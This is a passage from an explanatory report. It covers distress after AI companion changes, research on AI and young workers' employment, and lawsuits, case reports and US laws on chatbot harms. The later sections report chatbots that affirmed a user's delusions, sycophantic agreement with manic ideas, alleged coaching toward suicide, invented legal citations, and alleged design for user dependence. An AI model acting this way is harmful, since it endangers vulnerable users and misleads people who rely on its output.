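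These are increases in odds, so the changes in the number of posts can be small. If 2 per cent of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, an increase of 11.5 per cent in the odds would raise that to about 2.2 per cent. The estimate is also uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent in the odds. Stress tended to fade over the two weeks after an event.

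Changes in who posts could explain part of the result. Someone who has never written on the Replika forum may do so when the company removes a feature, while people who are content have little reason to write. The share of distressed posts would then rise even if no regular member felt worse. Do and colleagues measured whole forums rather than following individuals, so they can't tell whether members felt worse or different people were posting. They also included changes that left the companion available only when users had visibly objected to those changes, which may exaggerate the average reaction.

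Smaller studies describe how individuals experience the loss. Do and colleagues cite one in which 58 Soulmate users answered questions around the time the app closed. Most found the loss emotionally complicated, many compared it to a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. Their answers show how painful the loss can be, but can't be used to estimate how common such pain is, because the participants had chosen to talk about it.

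Companies may be able to ease such losses by warning users in advance. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that a conversation with an AI character would end, particularly if they were strongly attached to it. In the Reddit data, the immediate effect was not clearly worse when users lacked adequate warning, but 19 events are too few to rule out a difference. A company that plans to retire a model could test whether longer notice helps by giving some users a week and others two months, then asking both groups how they are coping.

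## Employment records and the question of displacement

Before economists can test whether AI displaces workers, they have to decide which jobs it threatens. Many begin with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In 2024 Eloundou and colleagues published ratings of how much language models could help with those tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0. The exposure of her occupation is:

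(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.6

This score measures what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. The Anthropic Economic Index measures actual use by matching conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and sorting them into automating and augmenting use. The index doesn't cover a bookkeeper's use of ChatGPT or of the AI inside her accounting software.

Researchers group occupations by their exposure to AI and compare employment changes across the groups. Exposed occupations tend to be office jobs that require a degree and that people can do from home, so other changes affecting such jobs can look like effects of AI.

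### A gap among the youngest workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison using records from ADP, a US payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations.

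The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. To find how far exposed employment has fallen behind, divide one by the other:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

For every 1,000 exposed jobs that young people held in November 2022, they now hold 890. If those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, they would hold 1,100. The shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19 per cent of 1,100. Almost half of it is growth that never happened, so the 19 per cent is not the share of exposed jobs that young people lost.

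The 19 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how many young people are out of work. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten would-be programmers become care workers instead, the groups change to 90 and 110. Exposed employment is then 18 per cent lower than other employment, even though everyone has a job. In the ADP sample, the exposed groups provided about 57 per cent of young people's jobs at the start, and growth in other jobs offset most of their decline. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2 per cent while employment in every older age group grew, so young people did fall behind older workers.

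By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave figures of 13 and 16 per cent, which still circulate. Those came from a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, so reading 13, 16 and 19 as a single trend would overstate how fast the gap has grown.

The next table breaks the results down by age. The first column of results compares the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed. The other two columns show how employment changed in occupations where automating or augmenting use of Claude was one standard deviation above average, with the other kind of use and overall use held constant.

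| Age | Most exposed group compared with least | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

In the first column, only the figure for the youngest workers is clearly different from zero. Using AI to automate work is associated with lower employment for people under 31, and the link weakens with age. Using it to augment work is associated with slightly higher employment for people over 40, but has no clear link to employment for beginners. This offers little support for the hope that AI will help novices compete with experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with later data on how people use Claude.

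### Fewer hires and little change in pay

Employers reduced young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. After 2022, workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and among young workers the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations. A 24-year-old already working in customer service was therefore no more likely than before to lose that job, but someone leaving college had fewer openings to apply for.

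Base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or the ADP data may miss part of the adjustment because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

One possible reason beginners suffer more is that AI is better at codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. A new tax adviser knows the rules but hasn't yet learned which clients forget to mention a second income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much each occupation relies on each kind of knowledge from its requirements for schooling, experience and training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The link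 between codified knowledge and slower entry-level growth disappeared after they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees, so it may reflect some other problem in the market for graduates. The link between tacit knowledge and faster growth for experienced workers remained after the same adjustment.

### Whether the gap extends beyond ADP's clients

ADP's records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. They would also miss young people who found similar work at new, small companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The range of uncertainty around the survey estimate included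 zero.

The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell behind by 7 points in the ADP data but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey could account for some of this difference. It would still be unwise to apply the 19 per cent figure to every young worker in the United States, because the evidence is much stronger for white-collar industries.

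Another government source supports the direction of the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tucker, which used administrative employment records and found a consistent pattern by age and by industries' exposure to AI.

### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If AI had closed off many first jobs, one might expect unemployment among recent graduates to rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers.

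They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the graduate unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this wider measure didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

This result doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café counts as employed in the survey Fairlie and Wu used, but not as employed in an exposed occupation in the ADP data. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the four previous years. If AI had been reducing hiring gradually since 2022, those earlier summers would already include some of that reduction. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026,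 up 1.6 points in three years, a slow rise that a search for a sudden jump could miss.

Some graduates seem to be settling for worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among graduates of the most exposed subjects, initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This helps explain why base pay in the ADP data barely changed. An accountancy graduate who takes a shop job earns less even if the pay for both jobs stays the same.

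An average for all graduates could hide such losses. If one graduate in five had studied a highly exposed subject and the employment rate fell by 5 percentage points in that group alone, the average would fall by 1 point. A monthly household survey includes few graduates aged 22 to 25, so a change that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Where the findings conflict

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in an analysis published on 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly tracked AI's arrival either. The finding on total employment agrees with the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and even a large loss among them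 barely changes the total.

Researchers disagree about AI's effect on unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations weren't leaving or losing their jobs faster, but they took longer to find new ones. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, also found that job-finding had slowed more in highly exposed occupations. The decline was largest for people with stable employment histories, so the slowdown may not be limited to beginners.

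The Dallas Fed attributes lower youth employment in exposed occupations mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, such as students who have a job waiting when they graduate. It found that low job-finding rates among the unemployed mattered less. The Dallas Fed and Kaymak disagree about who is having trouble, but both blame a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

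How the statistics classify people may explain some of the difference. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. People looking for a first job have no previous occupation, so a study of unemployment by occupation can't count them as unemployed programmers, even if they have applied only for programming jobs. Their absence would show up in a study of who enters each occupation. To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow the same people from college into work and record the jobs they applied for.

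Unemployment insurance claims record layoffs but exclude people who were never hired. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026, but claims rose among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from exposed occupations had fallen by about 4 per cent on one measure of exposure and 9 per cent on another. The increases are hard to reconcile with the claim that employers have only stopped hiring. But California has an unusual concentration of technology companies, many of which hired heavily in the pandemic, so layoffs there may not be typical.

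Individual companies can replace labour with AI without total employment falling. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens found firms replacing labour with AI, with costs 20 to 25 times lower for the work that AI took over. He warns that this does not show what happens to total employment, because demand for people who set up and maintain AI systems could grow faster. The task-based model also implies that a company's savings may create work elsewhere.

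### How many jobs are missing

A report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

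The shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the expected number of jobs would be about 1.1 million lower, and most of the 1.5 million shortfall would disappear. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes, so it would be a mistake to describe the shortfall as jobs that AI destroyed.

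The fall of 700,000 in white-collar jobs and the 4 per cent growth in the most exposed occupations in the payroll study can both be right, because they cover different categories of jobs. The payroll study's main sample also leaves out firms that closed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment in the sample grew faster than in national statistics. Their comparison between age groups is more reliable than their figure for total growth.

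The Burning Glass report also has some evidence about beginners. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the wider economy. Advertisements are a weaker measure than payrolls, because employers sometimes post jobs they don't intend to fill.

Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. This closely resembles the American payroll result. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially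 reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

In a survey by Dixon, about 3 per cent of workers reported losing a job to AI. Laid-off workers may not know whether AI was the reason, since an employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or avoid mentioning it. Graduates who can't find a first job have no job loss to report, so the survey misses the kind of displacement for which the payroll evidence is strongest.

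### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that pay more to borrow often hire less. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute the view that AI caused the decline in young people's employment, and rising rates are one of the main alternative explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by adjusting for characteristics of each occupation. The table shows how these adjustments affected the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

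| Adjustment | Gap, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

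Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them are often jobs AI can't do, such as construction. The test is imperfect because it relies on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, and doesn't measure whether young workers are more sensitive than older ones. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, which is separate evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

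The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the same researchers report that after they adjusted for firm-wide changes, the decline in exposed jobs became notable only in 2024. They conclude that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024 than of one that began in late 2022, when employers had had almost no time to reorganise work around ChatGPT.

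The fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is too large to be only a correction by companies that hired too many office workers during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, this employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had cancelled the earlier rise by about November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level. The result also barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

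However, recent graduates were losing their employment advantage before ChatGPT came out. Employ America, a research group, traces a downward trend in their employment relative to other workers back to the 2010s. Their lead over all workers peaked at 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021, then fell by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the year after it. Whatever caused the earlier decline may still be reducing their lead.

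The economist David Deming thinks remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the decline seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT's release. Beginners who work from home can't easily turn to a colleague for help, so an employer with remote staff may prefer people who already know the job. The same article describes New York Fed research that found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

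Remote work and AI exposure are difficult to separate because the same jobs usually have both. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks are exceptions, since they have to be at their workplace but AI could do much of their work. Among such jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found that young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. Researchers still disagree about how much it explains. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained. They think differences between the data sources are the most likely reason for the conflicting results, though the two studies also defined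 junior workers differently.

### A weak job market and disrupted schooling

Young people find it harder to get work whenever employers stop hiring, with or without AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak labour market, because unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. That is a good argument against blaming AI for the general weakness, but it doesn't explain why, among people of the same age, employment fell in jobs exposed to AI and grew in others.

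A general slowdown in hiring could explain part of that difference if exposed jobs depend more on new recruits. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later, while a 23-year-old warehouse worker may have been hired at 18. Fewer openings would then reduce employment in this age group more in exposed jobs than in others. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and a noisier one among people aged 18 to 21, for whom the difference in starting age matters less.

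The economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens emphasise the slowdown but give AI a smaller role. According to Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for skills needed in AI jobs. This isn't an estimate of how many jobs AI took over, because an employer who turns down a graduate who can't use AI tools is still hiring a person.

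The hardest explanation to rule out is that school and college closures during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, which would hurt employment in jobs that require degrees. In the table of adjustments, comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remaining 9 points could be due to chance. But if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, this adjustment would also remove some of AI's real effect. There are also few close matches, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates. Employment still fell in the most exposed of the jobs that few graduates do, which poor preparation at college can't explain.

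This evidence makes it likely that AI has begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but how much of the gap it accounts for is still unknown. The best test would compare similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI, but ADP's data have no company names, so researchers can't match them with records of AI use. The closest substitute so far compares US states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states that used Claude most, with the smallest fall in the states that used it least. The states with high use may also have more technology companies, so the comparison is only weak evidence that AI caused the fall.

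### Proposals for helping workers

US workers generally need recent earnings to claim unemployment benefits, so new graduates who haven't found a job usually don't qualify. Higher benefits would help the laid-off Californians whose claims have risen, but not most of the young people affected by reduced hiring.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than compensate people for lost work with cash payments. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would help unemployed young people whether AI, interest rates or remote work had kept employers from hiring them. The proposal would do less for a trainee who wants to become an accountant, and it depends on AI producing enough taxable revenue.

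RAISE US concentrates on training and on helping workers change occupations. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) reports that about two dozen companies and philanthropies support the group. The findings on codified and tacit knowledge are a reason to choose the training carefully. If AI is replacing people who know only what a course can teach, another course may not help them much. Paid placements would give them experience, which seems to protect older workers. Subsidies for these placements would directly encourage employers to hire, although some of the money would go to employers who would have hired the same people anyway.

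The payroll data also offer some evidence for Acemoglu and colleagues' proposal to develop AI that supports workers, since employment fell where people used AI mainly to automate. But where people used AI to augment their work, the benefits went to workers over 40. Tools that make experienced staff more productive could give employers even less reason to hire beginners, so policymakers trying to help young workers would have to check that their policies reached them.

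Governments could also collect better data. California's employment department already works with Hyman and colleagues to publish monthly figures on claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish indicators from the ADP records. Neither covers every employer and every new hire. US employers report wages to state agencies each quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Adding occupation to these reports would let researchers see whether the young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients had found the same kind of work elsewhere.

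## Lawsuits, case reports and the laws that followed

Trials of AI companionship have mostly found small average effects, but American legislators have responded mainly to cases of severe harm to individuals. Two cases that drew much of the attention involved teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots.

### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that he had a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which argued that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. A federal judge rejected that defence in May 2025 and let most of her claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would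 support a legal claim, so the ruling didn't settle what caused Setzer's death. Character.AI settled this case and several others in early 2026, before any court had decided the cause.

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

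OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI accuses him of deliberately getting around its safety filters. The family's lawyer, it reports, accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

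The 100 referrals don't settle the matter for either side. They show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a risk, but recommending a helpline and then continuing the same conversation may do little to protect someone. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The chat log can't show whether a stronger safeguard would have saved Raine, so a court has to judge what he would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or alerted his parents.

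The Raine case is now part of a much larger proceeding. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). One judge will handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but each plaintiff must still prove what happened to them or their relative. By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, and the litigation could last for years.

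State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

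These suits could be easier to win than the families' suits, because a state suing over misleading safety claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. A win for the states would therefore be weaker evidence that ChatGPT has caused any deaths.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was also losing large amounts of cash.

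*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two buyers from an auction in December: Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company that bid more than $32 million for the Character.AI platform, and Disney, which bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. If nobody had made a suitable offer, Character.AI would have closed the platform, and users who depended on a companion would have lost it.

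The attorneys general of 42 states tried to block the sale because it would transfer users' intimate conversations. They say the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts to the buyer. It can keep that promise only for accounts it knows belong to minors, so the chats of a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 might still be sold.

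### Delusions and the problem of earlier illness

Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases of delusions that developed during long chatbot use. In 2025 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy.

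But she had also been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and gone back to long sessions with chatbots, so it is unclear which of these caused the relapse.

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients more systematically for such cases. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. We can't calculate a rate of harm from these figures, because doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots or write down the answer. Some of the 38 might also have become just as ill without using a chatbot.

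A 2026 paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, reviews existing research on companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. According to Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, the severe outcomes the paper lists include addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. The paper also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. Dupré's headline claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm is stronger than the paper's finding that extensive use can be linked to it.

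These cases are hard to interpret because an existing illness can cause heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep very little, talk constantly and be certain they have made a great discovery. If they spend three nights discussing it with ChatGPT and go to hospital on the fourth day, the chats came before the diagnosis but not necessarily before the illness. To find out which came first, a doctor would need evidence from before the long chats began, such as medical records, messages to friends or a relative's account of the person's sleep.

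A user's earlier illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause either. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A friend who heard such ideas might have called a doctor, but a sycophantic chatbot may agree with them, as Claude did in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed. A chatbot could therefore prolong or worsen an episode that it didn't start. American courts generally allow claims for aggravating an existing condition, but the claimant has to show how much worse the defendant made it.

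### Invented citations and other mistakes at work

Cases of overreliance at work are often easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a cited document exists. In 2023 a federal court in New York fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting nonexistent precedents generated by ChatGPT. Their client was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a precedent was real, and it replied that it was. The lawyers stood by the citations even after the airline and the judge questioned whether the cases existed. The court dismissed the client's claim because he had sued too late, so the fake precedents harmed the lawyers more clearly than they harmed him.

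In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, which had cost about A$440,000. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report, which cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The lawyers had faced an opponent with every reason to check their brief, but Deloitte's client accepted and published the report. An academic outside the project noticed the errors.

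CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. This is a less certain example of overreliance, because an expert can use a chatbot without accepting anything false, and a jury may distrust his report even if it is accurate.

The best-known count of court cases involving material invented by AI is a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025. It includes cases involving people who represented themselves as well as lawyers. Like other collections of cases, it doesn't give an error rate.

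Overreliance outside work can have worse consequences and be harder to prove. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Even if the advice was wrong, he has to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

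### What a case can establish

A well-documented case can show that a harm is possible, how it came about and which safeguard failed. In the Avianca case, for example, the lawyer's check was worthless because he asked the same system that had made the mistake. Lawsuits can also add evidence that researchers rarely see, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Much of that evidence may remain private if the parties settle.

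Each side in a lawsuit also chooses which messages to quote. OpenAI argues that Raine's full chat history supports a different conclusion from the family's, and outsiders can't assess that claim from a few extracts. In the Deloitte case, by contrast, anyone could look up the references.

Even many convincing cases can't establish an average effect. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within about a year. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, so if ChatGPT's users resembled everyone else and the chatbot had no effect on them:

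900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year

Some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some of the conversations would look damning. By the same arithmetic, a small number of lawsuits isn't reassuring. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent, 810 more people would die each year, many times the number of deaths in the lawsuits, while if it lowered the rate by 1 per cent, it would prevent 810 deaths a year that wouldn't show up in lawsuits.

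### Laws on companion chatbots

California passed the best-known American law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is AI. The company must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

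Many other states followed. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Most of this legislation concerns emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusions, and ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. A White House order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety, which is one reason several states concentrated on children.

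JCOTS doubts that laws should treat companion apps separately, because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots, which can behave similarly. It advises Virginia to regulate features such as sycophancy and tactics that prolong conversations, rather than particular topics or products. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up general-purpose assistants, also supports a broad approach. But a law that covers every chatbot also burdens tools that pose little emotional risk, such as one that answers questions about a gas bill.

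The federal government has mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and four other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. The ban could apply to a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving, but a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the likelihood of significant harm. Regulators have found it easier to use data protection law. Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika in 2023, partly because of risks to children, and fined its maker €5 million in 2025.

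### Whether the safeguards work

Companies have also changed their products. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls that autumn and later began to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. There is little evidence that such measures protect people. JCOTS calls the available policy solutions untested and points to a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting. It still recommends legislation, partly because voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed to prevent harm.

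Reminding users that a chatbot is software may not help much, since the survey by Sahandi and Banks suggests that many already accept this. Reminders to take a break every three hours would affect only extreme users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The social users in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged about five and a half hours, so break reminders might reach more of them, but California requires these reminders only for known minors.

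From July 2027, companies will have to report the number of crisis referrals to California each year. A high number could mean that a chatbot is good at recognising danger, that it raises many false alarms or that a few users are receiving the same message repeatedly. If OpenAI's account is right, Raine alone would have added more than 100 to the total. It would be more useful to know how many people contacted a helpline after a referral and how they were a month later, but it would be difficult to collect that information without deterring people from seeking help.

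Age limits depend on finding the children. Take the attorneys general's figures for Character.AI, 2.1 million minors among 21 million accounts, and suppose that software recognises 90 per cent of minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults:

| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
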